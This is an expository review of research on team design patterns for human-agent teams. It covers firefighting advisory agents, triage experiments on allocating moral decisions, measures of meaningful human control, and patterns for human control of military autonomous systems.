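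They designed three patterns, in which the agent has more and more responsibility. An informing agent keeps people up to date, an advising agent also recommends actions, and a deciding agent chooses actions and carries them out. The table for the advising agent, slightly condensed, has these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Advising agent |
| Description | Both parties monitor the environment, and the human also works on the mission. When the agent detects a change, it recalculates its model, displays the new situation, recommends an action and explains why. The human accepts or declines. |
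| Structure | The diagram |
| Example | New gas measurements change the predicted cloud. The agent shows the new cloud and recommends further places to measure. |
| Requirements | The human understands well enough what is happening. The agent understands what the change implies and can suggest actions. It can explain the change and its advice. The human trusts its ability to advise. |
| Advantages | The human gets active help with decisions. The agent needs to understand only the change that prompted its advice, not the implications of the action it proposes. |
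| Disadvantages | Constant suggestions may annoy the human. Poorly calibrated advice may confuse or distract. The agent can give only advice that its designers prepared. |

Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. An engineer can test whether an explanation appears with every recommendation, but testing whether the human understands "well enough", or trusts the agent to the right degree, requires a threshold that the table doesn't give.

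The second advantage mainly benefits the engineer, who has less to build. A fire commander could reasonably consider it a drawback that the agent cannot assess the consequences of the actions it recommends. The last disadvantage applies only to an agent with a fixed set of advice. A learned agent might recommend something that no designer had thought of, which would remove that disadvantage but make it harder to meet the requirement that the agent explain its advice.

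Beuker and colleagues turned the patterns into screens using interaction design patterns, which specify details such as how the agent presents new information. For the decision whether to alert the public, for instance, all three agents faced the same situation but each offered a different kind of support. In an online survey, nineteen firefighters with leading roles then worked through a chlorine spill after a train accident and a sulfur dioxide leak from an industrial site, with simulated help from the informing and advising agents. Afterwards they saw how a deciding agent would have handled three of the decisions.

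The firefighters' preferences depended heavily on the decision. For warning colleagues inside the danger zone, 74% would let the deciding agent act by itself, while the same percentage wanted the advising agent for alerting the public. Expertise may also have mattered, since specialists in hazardous materials followed the advising agent's recommendations 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% for commanders and policy makers. The firefighters' situation awareness was high (they answered 87% of the questions about the situation correctly) and did not differ between the informing and advising agents.

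The survey gives good reason not to choose one pattern for a whole mission. Beuker and colleagues planned a further pattern that would use work agreements, like those in the 2016 catalogues, to set which of the three patterns applies to each decision and person. The survey is more limited as evidence about the patterns themselves. Participants judged screens, so their answers don't show whether the diagrams and tables help designers. They also answered without the pressure of a real incident, and a short survey can hardly show whether constant suggestions become annoying on a long shift.

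### Teams that depend on other teams

Most of the drawings so far have one human and one agent. In 2021, Schraagen, Barnhoorn, van Schendel and Willeke van Vught addressed missions in which crewed and uncrewed systems work in different places and decision-making authority has to be flexible. They call the group that carries out such a mission a hybrid multi-team system. It consists of several interdependent teams, each with any number of humans and semi-autonomous agents.

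Suppose a helicopter crew is waiting to pick up a casualty. It can't land until a ground team has secured the site, and the ground team can't go in until another team's drone has searched it. A delay in the search will hold up the helicopter crew even if it has no contact with the drone.

Schraagen and colleagues designed patterns that inform team members about such dependencies during the mission. The patterns are meant to support observability, predictability and directability, the three properties that coactive design requires. In the example, observability means the crew can see that the drone has searched half the site. Predictability means the crew can tell from its route that the search will take another six minutes. Directability means someone can have it search the landing spot first.

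Directability is the hardest of these to arrange across teams, because the drone belongs to someone else. The helicopter crew may see exactly what it needs the drone to do and still have no right to order it. Besides describing the dependency, a designer therefore has to specify whether the crew can redirect the drone or only ask its operators to do so.

Schraagen and colleagues demonstrated their patterns for several hybrid teams and concluded that they are a viable way to provide all three properties. This is evidence that the patterns can supply the right information, but showing that people coordinate better with it would require comparing teams that have the information with teams that don't. Scale is also a difficulty, because a busy pilot has to find the pair of teams whose dependence on each other matters, and the number of possible pairs grows from three with three teams to 45 with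 ten.

### Where two readers can differ

The language has no fixed form. Indirect work is pale red on TU Delft's course site and has a dotted fill in the patterns for information agents. Van Stijn draws tasks as labeled blocks that the figures carry, and makes the blocks for indirect work partly transparent. The versions conflict more sharply over the color red. It marks direct work on the course site, but in van Stijn's thesis, which follows an extension by van der Waa and others, it marks a task that may call for moral judgment. A reader who knows only one version could think that a guide dog's owner who is scanning for trouble is working directly toward the team's goal.

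A legend would fix that, but some misunderstandings arise even within one version. Van Stijn asked 20 researchers at one institute to rate four patterns for reducing bias in a medical AI system. Most found the patterns understandable, and their ratings did not depend on their field of expertise, which is encouraging for a language that has to work across professions. The only pattern that ran in a cycle scored significantly lower than two of the others. Its ambiguous parts included the handover from machine to human and the joint work of changing the model.

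The written comments were more critical. Respondents found the distinction between direct and indirect work inconsistent. They also confused the types of arrow, especially when working out who was supposed to start a transition. They weren't always sure of the order of tasks within a frame, or whether a task was continuous or recurring. Some asked what "standby" and "together" meant. Many wanted to know how the information would reach the human, which van Stijn would leave to interaction design patterns.

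Van Stijn concludes that the language can describe designs unambiguously, but these comments seem to contradict that. The ratings don't resolve the question because they measure only whether people felt they understood a pattern, and two people could both give a pattern the highest rating while imagining different teams.

Two engineers could build different systems from the same drawing of phased autonomy. One might take the dotted fill in the analyst's head to mean constant watching and provide a live view of everything the agents do, while the other might take it to mean a check every ten minutes and provide a summary. In the first system, the handover might end when the analyst confirms it, and in the second, after 20 seconds whether or not the analyst is ready. Both engineers could claim that their system follows the drawing, but only the first system makes sure the analyst is ready before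 control changes hands.

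## 2020–2021: Patterns for moral decisions and a test with medical staff

A drawing of phased autonomy doesn't show whether the agents are counting trucks or choosing whom to put under surveillance. Designers who want to reserve moral decisions for people need a way to mark them, so van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) added color to the notation in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*. Blue stands for ordinary work and red for work connected with moral decisions.

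Besides deciding, red work includes indirect work. Someone has to notice that a situation calls for a moral decision, a task called moral supervision. Someone may also have to explain to the decision-maker what is at stake. If a machine is to apply people's values, those people first have to state them in a form that engineers can build in, a step called value elicitation.

Agents differ in how much of the red work they can do. An ordinary agent can do none of it, a partial moral agent can help a person, for instance by spotting a moral question, and a full moral agent can make the decision alone. In their 2021 experiment, van der Waa and colleagues drew these abilities as hearts, which the military patterns of 2023 reuse. People always have a full heart. An agent with a full heart can recognize and resolve a moral decision, one with half a heart can only recognize it, and one with no heart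 can do neither.

They argue that half a heart requires a less sophisticated model of human values than a full one. This is plausible when the signs are simple, such as two patients and one free bed. It is less plausible for the drone over the village, where most of the difficulty is in recognizing the funeral.

### Four ways to allocate a moral decision

The 2020 paper contains four example patterns, which differ mainly in who notices that a moral decision has come up.

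| Pattern | Who notices | Who decides | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The human, who supervises all the work | The human | With too much or too little to watch, the human misses moral decisions and may become a scapegoat |
| Supported moral decision-making | The human, who watches only for moral questions | The human, after the agent explains the situation | Watching is dull, and the explanation may bias the decision |
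| Coactive moral decision-making | The agent, while the human does other work | Both together, after a handover | The human cannot intervene in the agent's work, and the handover may take too long |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | The agent | The agent, using values elicited beforehand | People's values may be impossible to elicit adequately, and it is hard to tell when to repeat the process |

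Drones could search an area, profile people who behave suspiciously and warn them. Profiling someone intrudes on their privacy, but not profiling them may put others at risk. If the operator supervises everything, each extra drone takes more attention, and eventually some drones profile people without anyone having decided that they should. In the coactive pattern, the drones call the operator when they find someone to profile, so one operator can supervise more drones. However, the operator depends on the drones to recognize every such case and will not hear about any they miss.

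In a surgical example of the supported pattern, a surgeon interrupts a robot to repair a complication, and the robot points out that the repair would reduce the patient's quality of life in a way the patient had earlier said they did not want. The surgeon still decides, but the robot has supplied a fact that is easy to forget in an emergency. The weakness is that the robot also selects which facts to mention.

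Van der Waa and colleagues considered the autonomous pattern impossible to implement effectively in 2020, but included it partly to show what it would require. They also acknowledged that patterns assign responsibility within a team without settling who is legally responsible, and that the number of possible patterns grows very quickly when designers nest and link them.

Van Stijn also criticised the notation for having little room for what goes on in the human's mind, and its developers for using it only to classify arrangements and not to design a system. Van Stijn therefore used it to design part of a digital assistant for diabetes care, with patterns for reducing harmful bias in machine learning models and for sharing patients' data with care staff and developers. *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, by Van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, presents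 the work on bias as a case study. The bias patterns concern people who examine and change a model as well as people who work alongside it.

### A hospital with too few beds

For their experiment, van der Waa and colleagues simulated a hospital's emergency unit during a pandemic. The participant plays a doctor who sends each arriving patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There aren't enough beds, so the doctor has to choose who gets the last one. Patients also get worse while they wait, so a careful decision about one patient can harm another.

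The experiment compared three patterns:

- **Advice only.** The agent recommends care for each patient and shows statistics, such as the chance of survival with each kind of care. The human makes every decision.
- **Divided triage.** The agent keeps the routine patients and passes the moral decisions to the human, who can change this division at any time.
- **Full autonomy.** The agent decides everything, using values that the human stated beforehand. The human watches and can ask for explanations but cannot overrule the agent. What the human learns is meant to improve the next round of value elicitation.

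All the agents followed simple rules, which limits how far the results apply to learned agents. The agent's advice was based on the answers of ten people who were not medical experts, who had said what care they would give each patient if beds were unlimited. The agent recommended the most popular choice that was still available.

In the other two patterns, the agent gave each patient a score. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild ones for 1. The participant had filled in a questionnaire on whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority. For each factor the participant considered relevant, the agent added 0.25 if the patient belonged to the preferred group and subtracted 0.25 otherwise. Patients with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

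Suppose a participant gives priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents, and has no preference about gender. A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care. A childless 70-year-old shopkeeper with the same symptoms scores 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and goes home. Even with severe symptoms, the shopkeeper would score only 2.25 and go to the ward. The participant may have meant these preferences only for choosing between equally sick patients, but under this rule they can outweigh how sick a patient is.

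The rule for recognizing a moral decision was just as simple. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, the agent in divided triage passed both to the human. The autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first. Half a heart therefore amounted to a check for equal scores. If the nurse with 2.75 points and a severely ill patient with 3.25 both needed the last intensive care bed, the check would not alert the human because their scores would differ.

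### What the health professionals reported

Seven health professionals took part in November 2020, in sessions of about two hours. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Everyone first triaged 16 patients alone, then did a round of 16 with each pattern, always in the same order: advice only, divided triage, full autonomy. Technical problems kept one person from trying divided triage. The participants thought aloud as they worked and filled in questionnaires, which served mainly as a starting point for interviews. They rated the realism of the task and of its pressures at about 76 out of 100.

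With advice only, they found the work strenuous but felt adequately in control. Their agreement with the statement that they felt responsible for the patients averaged 4.58 out of 5. Five ranked this pattern first, mainly because they made all the decisions themselves. (Other passages of the paper put the number who preferred it at three, or at all seven.)

The participants said that when the advice matched their own opinion, they took it as confirmation, and when it didn't, many changed their decision. They assumed it represented what doctors in general would do. One of them said, "All those other doctors probably know best," but the recommendations came from the ten non-experts.

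Divided triage felt faster, and all participants valued being able to overrule the division. They felt slightly less responsible (4.16). Most struggled to keep an overview because they and the agent were filling the same intensive care beds. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, which took up much of the time the pattern was supposed to save. Two participants relied on the agent and didn't feel this pressure. Another deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner.

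Full autonomy made everyone uncomfortable. Six of the seven participants liked it least, and the seventh favored it only if the human could overrule the agent. Participants also felt least responsible for the patients under full autonomy. Some recognized their own values in the agent's decisions, but nobody felt that stating those values beforehand gave them control. Several lost the motivation to supervise, which is a problem for any design that counts prior control as meaningful human control, because the supervisor is supposed to notice when the instructions are producing bad results.

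The explanations were meant to prevent blind trust, but participants seldom read them while working. When the agent only gave advice, some said they had too little time to read so much text, and one felt that advice from other doctors needed no explanation. When the agent was fully autonomous, a participant said that reading one explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients. In retrospect, all participants found the explanations useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that people who already trust an agent too much see no reason to read its explanations.

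### What seven interviews can support

A study like this is a good way to find faults in a design. A few participants are enough to show that sharing beds undermines a division of labor, or that nobody has time for the explanations. Because the participants described what they were doing and why, designers can also learn what caused the faults and address those causes. Several disadvantages that van der Waa and colleagues had listed in advance appeared in practice, including discomfort with supervising and a tendency to ignore explanations under time pressure.

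These averages can't be used to compare the patterns. Two or three people each changing their rating by one point would account for the gap between 4.58 and 4.16, and the averages don't cover the same people. For divided triage, the paper also reports the views of five participants and "the other two", though only six tried it.

Because the order of the rounds was fixed, the results have several possible explanations. By the last round, participants had practiced on 48 patients and may have been tired. Each round after the advice round had also given them less control, so full autonomy may have felt worse than it would have at the start. One complaint is direct evidence that earlier rounds affected later opinions. During divided triage, five participants complained that they no longer had the survival statistics the advising agent had shown them. This complaint also concerns the information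 on the screen, which differed between the patterns along with the division of authority.

The experiment tested full autonomy in a particularly limited way. In the pattern, people repeat the value elicitation after each task, improving the agent step by step. In the experiment, participants filled in the questionnaire once and could not change an answer to see the effect. They felt no sense of control, but this finding concerns a questionnaire completed only once and is weaker evidence about prior control that people can revise.

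### Whether feeling in control shows being in control

Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three ways to measure meaningful human control. Researchers can ask people how much control they experienced. They can compare the team's behavior with ethical guidelines, such as laws, codes of conduct or military rules of engagement. They can also compare that behavior with the moral values of the people involved, for example by asking them whether the team acted appropriately. A team doesn't need a human in the loop to score well on all three, so a team under prior control could pass.

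The 2021 experiment explored only the experience of control. Its questionnaire covered topics such as time pressure, responsibility and discomfort, but none of its eight statements was about whether the person could influence the agent, so that information had to come from the interviews.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried all three measures in a follow-up run in February 2021 with 21 people from outside medicine. Participants again began by working alone, but then worked with the three patterns in random order. The agents were somewhat better at recognizing hard cases. In divided triage, the agent now passed patients to the human if their scores were within half a point of each other, and alerted the human when a shortage of beds forced it to give less care than it otherwise would have.

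Neither self-rated control nor retrospective satisfaction with the decisions differed significantly between the patterns. However, compliance with the guidelines was highest in divided triage, followed by advice only and then full autonomy. More patients also survived in the two patterns that gave the human a part in the decisions. Ratings of control alone would not have revealed these differences. Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless call their subjective measures sensitive, although the ratings that varied measured how likable and believable the task was and how heavy the moral burden felt, rather than control.

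Compliance also has problems as a measure. An experienced ambulance nurse judged in advance which kinds of care would comply with the guidelines for each patient, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant could therefore be scored as non-compliant for sending a very sick but fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone worse off. Under full autonomy, compliance mostly reflects the quality of the scoring rule, and a better rule would raise it without giving the human more control. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team may comply by coincidence, and treat compliance as weak evidence.

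The measure of moral values failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between decisions and participants' stated values was close to zero for every pattern. It was −0.14 under full autonomy, even though that agent's scoring rule included the participant's own answers. This may be partly because each answer could change a patient's score by at most 0.2, while each step in symptom severity changed it by one point. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the questionnaire, which asked for abstract opinions about age or marital status instead of putting people in a situation where they had to choose.

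*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis from Radboud University, tested control more directly by giving some participants a biased agent. It used the triage task and the advice-only pattern, without explanations. The participants made every decision but did not correct for the agent's bias, which affected the team's results. This is strong evidence against relying on the feeling of control, because the health professionals had felt most in control with the advice-only pattern.

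Researchers later combined the measures. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman asked a focus group of five experts how to quantify control when a robot and a human divide decisions. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), they tested such a division with 72 people in a simulated fire.

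Their agents estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas fitted to 54 people's ratings of firefighting situations. The estimate for sending a firefighter in to rescue a victim starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.05 for every minute the building can still stand. It falls by another 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and by 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, the result is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. One agent passed decisions above 3.5 to the human, so it would hand this one over. The other had a threshold of 5.0, so it would make the decision itself unless the human stepped in.

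People's comfort with machine decisions turned negative at about 4.2, so Verhagen and colleagues counted it as a mistake if a participant left a decision between 4.2 and 5.0 to the more autonomous agent. Participants stepped in on only 27% of these decisions. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the agents, although one gave people 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. An operator who can't tell two such agents apart would have trouble judging how much control they have.

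Participants took back more decisions when the agent showed the possible consequences of each option than when it showed which factors had raised its estimate. This suggests that the content of the explanations may have been part of the problem in the triage experiment, in addition to the lack of time.

Verhagen and colleagues set the overall score to the lowest of five components: the 2021 survey of experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, correct interventions and felt moral responsibility. This meant that feeling confident could not make up for missing half the necessary interventions. Average scores were 51% with the less autonomous agent and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. Understanding of the agent was most often the lowest component. Experienced control was the lowest about twice as often with the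 less autonomous agent, probably because making more decisions is more demanding. Correct interventions were the lowest in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and 1% with the less autonomous one, so people can feel more in control while intervening correctly less often.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found a similar mismatch in partially automated driving. Researchers expected drivers who felt more in control to react faster when the automation failed without warning, but those drivers reacted more slowly. The driving mode with the higher ratings for control also had the faster reactions, which makes complacency a less likely explanation. Failures without warning are still a useful test of how quickly drivers respond when the automation gives no sign of a problem.

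## 2023–2024: Patterns for human control of military systems

One of the triage patterns let the agent make every moral decision by itself. In their 2023 chapter on military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues set a much stricter rule. Only people may make moral decisions, although a machine may carry out one that someone has already made. For a 2024 conference, van Diggelen and two researchers in Australia, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and Hussein Abbass, wrote a new set of patterns based on what the person in control has to know.

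### People decide and machines carry out

The 2023 rule requires designers to keep machines from making moral decisions and to give people the time, information and situation awareness to make those decisions well. A machine whose own behavior can influence how a moral decision turns out also breaks the rule, because it is taking part in that decision.

It is not always clear when this happens. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision the crew made at launch. An intelligent naval mine explodes when it recognizes a certain ship's acoustic signature, so its target is described less exactly. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralize threats must first classify a contact as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues place such cases on a spectrum and leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders. Two experts could disagree about the mine, so nobody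 can verify compliance with the rule by inspecting the machine alone.

The rule also covers much more than firing weapons. For example, software that labels ships as friendly or hostile may lead someone further down the chain of command to attack. The chapter cites an analysis with 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, and people make moral decisions throughout. Choosing not to act and passing the choice to someone else also count as moral decisions. Under this wide definition, few military tasks are free of moral decisions, so a designer has to split each task into parts and specify who does each one.

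### Ten ways to divide the work

The chapter's ten patterns do this splitting. The first four are building blocks, and most of the others combine or vary them.

| Pattern | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A machine does ordinary work |
| 2 | A human does moral work |
| 3 | A human and a machine do moral work together, for example when software estimates collateral damage and an officer chooses a course of action |
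| 4 | A machine does ordinary work while a human watches for moral questions |
| 5 | As in pattern 4, but the human takes over when a moral question comes up |
| 6 | A human does the moral part beforehand, and the machine does the rest during the mission |
| 7 | As in pattern 6, but several people share the moral part |
| 8 | A human gives instructions beforehand and also has control at the moment the machine carries out the decision |
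| 9 | A machine with a built-in model of human values does the moral work |
| 10 | As in pattern 5, but the machine recognizes the moral question and calls the human |

The two arrangements for the surveillance drone are patterns 5 and 6. In pattern 5, the operator takes over in mid-flight, and in pattern 6, the operator sets a rule before takeoff that forbids low flight over civilians. An operator who takes over can consider the people on the screen, which matters because the right altitude may be different for a family at a well than for a group unloading a truck at night.

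A ban on low flight applies equally to the family and the group with the truck. It also depends on the drone to recognize civilians, whereas a person does this in pattern 5. Yet the diagram for pattern 6 marks the drone's part as involving no moral work. If the drone mistakes people in the shade for bushes, it will fly low over them without anyone having decided that it should.

Van Diggelen and colleagues expect the best designs to use both kinds of control, with people making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and adjusting the plan at the last minute. Pattern 8 is one way to do this. They suggest it may also help prevent the emotional harm that some drone pilots suffer from killing at long range. They offer no evidence for this, and being involved until the last second could make the harm worse.

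Pattern 9 is hard to reconcile with the strict rule, because a drone with a model of human values would choose its own altitude over the village. The chapter describes the technology as immature and acknowledges that some people consider it incompatible with meaningful human control. But it also suggests that if all the machine's values come from people, its decisions might count as indirectly under human control, and that this may be the only feasible kind of prior control for very capable machines in complex settings. If that argument holds, a machine can make moral decisions as long as people supplied its values.

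The patterns support human control but don't guarantee it. Someone still has to make sure that a handover doesn't surprise the operator and that a person who gives instructions in advance knows enough about the setting. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, exactly what a team must arrange for this is not yet understood well enough and is a subject for the coming decade of research.

### Limiting where a machine may act

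Some machines have to act faster than any operator can, and this may be acceptable under certain conditions. Goalkeeper, a ship defense system made by Thales, can fire at missiles autonomously. Crews use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat these conditions as part of Goalkeeper's moral operational design domain, the conditions under which a system, as designed, will operate in a morally acceptable way.

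The term comes from Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and others, in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2021). In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which a car is designed to drive itself. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extended the idea to include where a system ought to operate, as well as where it can. Their simplest example is a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used only on nails.

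Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to define a system's domain explicitly and build in constraints that keep the system inside it. Geofencing keeps a drone within a boundary on a map, and envelope protection blocks commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to build in because people disagree about them and can't express them as numbers. The researchers expect the domain's boundaries to remain blurred, so they want people, not machines, to decide when a system may leave its domain and whether to use it at all.

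The domain makes a pattern's "use when" entry more concrete, but some conditions are easier to check than others. A ship's software can check that it is 20 kilometers from shore, but checking for nearby civilians depends on how well the crew or its sensors can detect them. Even Goalkeeper's domain needs to be set with care. Schraagen (2024) points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that such systems also destroy friendly targets whose speed and angle of approach fall within the limits operators have set.

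People who disagree about autonomous weapons in general can still agree about systems like this one. PAX, a Dutch peace organization, supports a ban on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and it is more worried about newer weapons than older defensive systems. Its *Increasing Complexity* (2023) gives three reasons why the older systems are easier to judge. The user knows roughly where the system will apply force. The user is also in the same place as the system and can adjust it or switch it off when the situation changes. Finally, the targets are simple enough for the user to understand what might trigger an attack.

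Van Diggelen and colleagues object to a general ban because control depends on people and context as well as on technology, so an inspector can't detect a lack of control in a weapon the way a chemist detects a banned substance. They would rather limit autonomy to certain contexts, for example by allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in cities. However, they accept that no context may be acceptable for a very harmful and unpredictable system, which would amount to a ban on that system.

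### When the operator gets the blame

Even in a suitable domain, the operator may become a moral crumple zone, a term Madeleine Clare Elish coined by analogy with cars. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the term means that the person nearest the machine takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

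One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died, less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation.

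The certification rules had a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. A team design pattern could lead to the same result if engineers checked only the length of a handover.

Elish does not find a moral crumple zone in every accident with a complex machine. When the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Operators seem to be most exposed to blame when they had even a small chance to act, and the takeover pattern always includes someone in that position.

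Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite a principle from Frank Flemisch and others that helps designers avoid this. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Whatever the diagram shows, an operator who is accountable for eight drones but can follow only two has too much responsibility.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out parts of their approach in an early project for the Dutch Ministry of Defense. The project concerned an unarmed, dog-shaped robot, similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. The robot would not need constant supervision, but it would handle unexpected situations less well than people do.

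The researchers set their scenario in Maresland, a fictional country with a separatist and terrorist group, where an explosion has damaged a block of flats. Nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence to prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. They added situations that might make control difficult, including a robot out of sight, a house search, triage of victims and a lost network connection.

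Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality, walking through it on a treadmill. Several said control was important but should not increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. When a robot was in view, they found it hard to tell whether it was friendly or hostile.

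The researchers turned these comments into requirements to limit communication and to show soldiers where the robot is and what it is doing. They suggested prior control as a way to meet the first requirement. Soldiers would not have to give approvals, but a robot following earlier instructions can easily be out of sight, and the soldiers felt they had less control when they couldn't see it. In the triage experiment, stating their values beforehand had also given health professionals little sense of control. A display of the robot's location would help only while the network connection lasts.

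A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in the mission, such as the safety of civilians, the safety of their own troops, and privacy. One said that if avoiding risk to their own troops had been the priority, they might as well have stayed at home. Another said they would always put care before speed. The soldiers saw the robots as assistants and wanted people to remain responsible. They considered human judgment still critical for triage. They expected trust to develop slowly and to be easy to lose.

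They also noticed practical problems the designers had not dealt with. The robot's camera, at a height of 70 centimeters, could miss a victim whom a standing person would see. The robot could not handcuff anyone, so it would need soldiers nearby if a search led to an arrest. An enemy who spotted the robot would know that more forces were coming.

The study did not test the ten patterns. Van Diggelen and colleagues had not chosen a pattern for the teams, and they left out artificial morality so that the dilemmas would be apparent. The reactions of eight soldiers to an imagined robot are useful for finding requirements, but to learn whether the takeover pattern works better than prior instructions, researchers would have to let soldiers use both.

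### What the person in control has to know

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass described five patterns that start from the human's state of mind. For each way of controlling a machine, they asked what a person must know or be able to foresee for the control to be meaningful.

| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs it while it acts | Situation awareness | A small reconnaissance drone |
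| Distributed real-time | Several people direct it together while it acts | Distributed situation awareness | The Reaper, a large armed drone |
| Prior | A person gives it precise instructions in advance | Anticipatory awareness | The Harpy, which searches for radars |
| Goal-based | A person gives it a goal in advance and it works out the actions | Anticipatory awareness and system understanding | A fictional assassination drone |
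| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust in the team | Soldiers and robots searching a house |

In real-time control, the operator of a small drone sees the view from the drone, gives an instruction and watches the effect. Even a reconnaissance flight can invade civilians' privacy, so the screen has to show enough for the operator to judge the effect on privacy as well.

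Operating a Reaper drone is too much work for one person. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together in a ground station and talk remotely with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Together they need the full information, though no single member does, and each piece has to reach the person who will act on it. If only the analyst knows that a building is a school, the pilot has to hear about it before the strike. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass consider the Reaper well designed for this, with trained operators, detailed video and a reliable satellite link.

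Prior control depends on anticipatory awareness, a person's ability to foresee the situations a machine will meet after deployment. This goes further than projection in Endsley's account of situation awareness. A drone operator using projection can see that a moving truck will reach a bridge in a minute, while a planner with anticipatory awareness considers events that no sensor could yet detect, such as a funeral that has not begun.

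The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. The user specifies a radar signature, and the Harpy then searches for up to two hours and attacks a matching radar without further human input. The time limit helps the user, who has to foresee only the next two hours. The weapon isn't meant for unpredictable places such as cities.

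Goal-based control gives the machine more freedom, so the person also needs system understanding, which is the ability to predict how the machine will turn a goal into actions. This doesn't require expertise in AI. For example, drivers who enter a destination in a navigation system know that the route will keep to the roads and obey basic traffic rules, even if they don't know how the system calculates it.

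The assassination drone comes from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to warn about such weapons. Swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill political opponents whose pictures someone has uploaded. To control such a drone, an operator would have to know what it does when bystanders surround the target, when two people look alike and when a face is partly hidden. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass think it unlikely that anyone could know this, and judge the weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical. Trusting the manufacturer would not help, because the manufacturer knows nothing about the particular attack and so has not made the moral decision either.

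Goal-based control relaxes the 2023 rule that a machine must have no influence on the outcome of a moral decision. The machine may choose its own actions as long as the operator can predict them well enough to prevent immoral behavior. This is easier to reconcile with machines that plan, but it makes control depend on how well a person can predict the machine's actions.

In the teaming example, two soldiers wait at the back of a building while two robot dogs scout ahead. One robot detects a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area and investigate. The other finds an insurgent in a closet with its thermal camera and guides the soldiers in to arrest the insurgent. Nobody steers the robots constantly or gives them a complete plan. The soldiers need good reasons to trust that the robots will do the right things and coordinate when necessary, and they build that trust by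 working with the robots.

### Choosing among 27 combinations

Designers arrive at these patterns through three choices, each with three options: what people control (the machine's actions, its goal or a joint activity), when they control it (in real time, beforehand or, as in teaming, now and then as the work requires) and who is in control (one human, several humans, or humans and machines together). This gives 27 combinations.

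The five patterns cover only some of the 27 combinations. A car's lane assist, for example, combines real-time control of actions with steering shared by the driver and the machine. A person who guides a ship by setting waypoints controls its goals in real time. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass call all 27 viable but don't describe each one. They admit that their choice of five may seem somewhat arbitrary, and say they picked the most significant kinds of military systems under debate. They also treat some options as points on a scale, since a detailed goal can be much like an instruction.

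Their rule is to pick a pattern whose requirements the team can meet, and to use a higher-numbered one only for a compelling reason. The patterns are numbered from 1 (real-time control) to 5 (teaming). Higher patterns need more sophisticated technology and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Good reasons for using them are the same ones that make armed forces want pilotless machines, such as jamming or radio silence. Unpredictable and risky tasks generally call for lower patterns.

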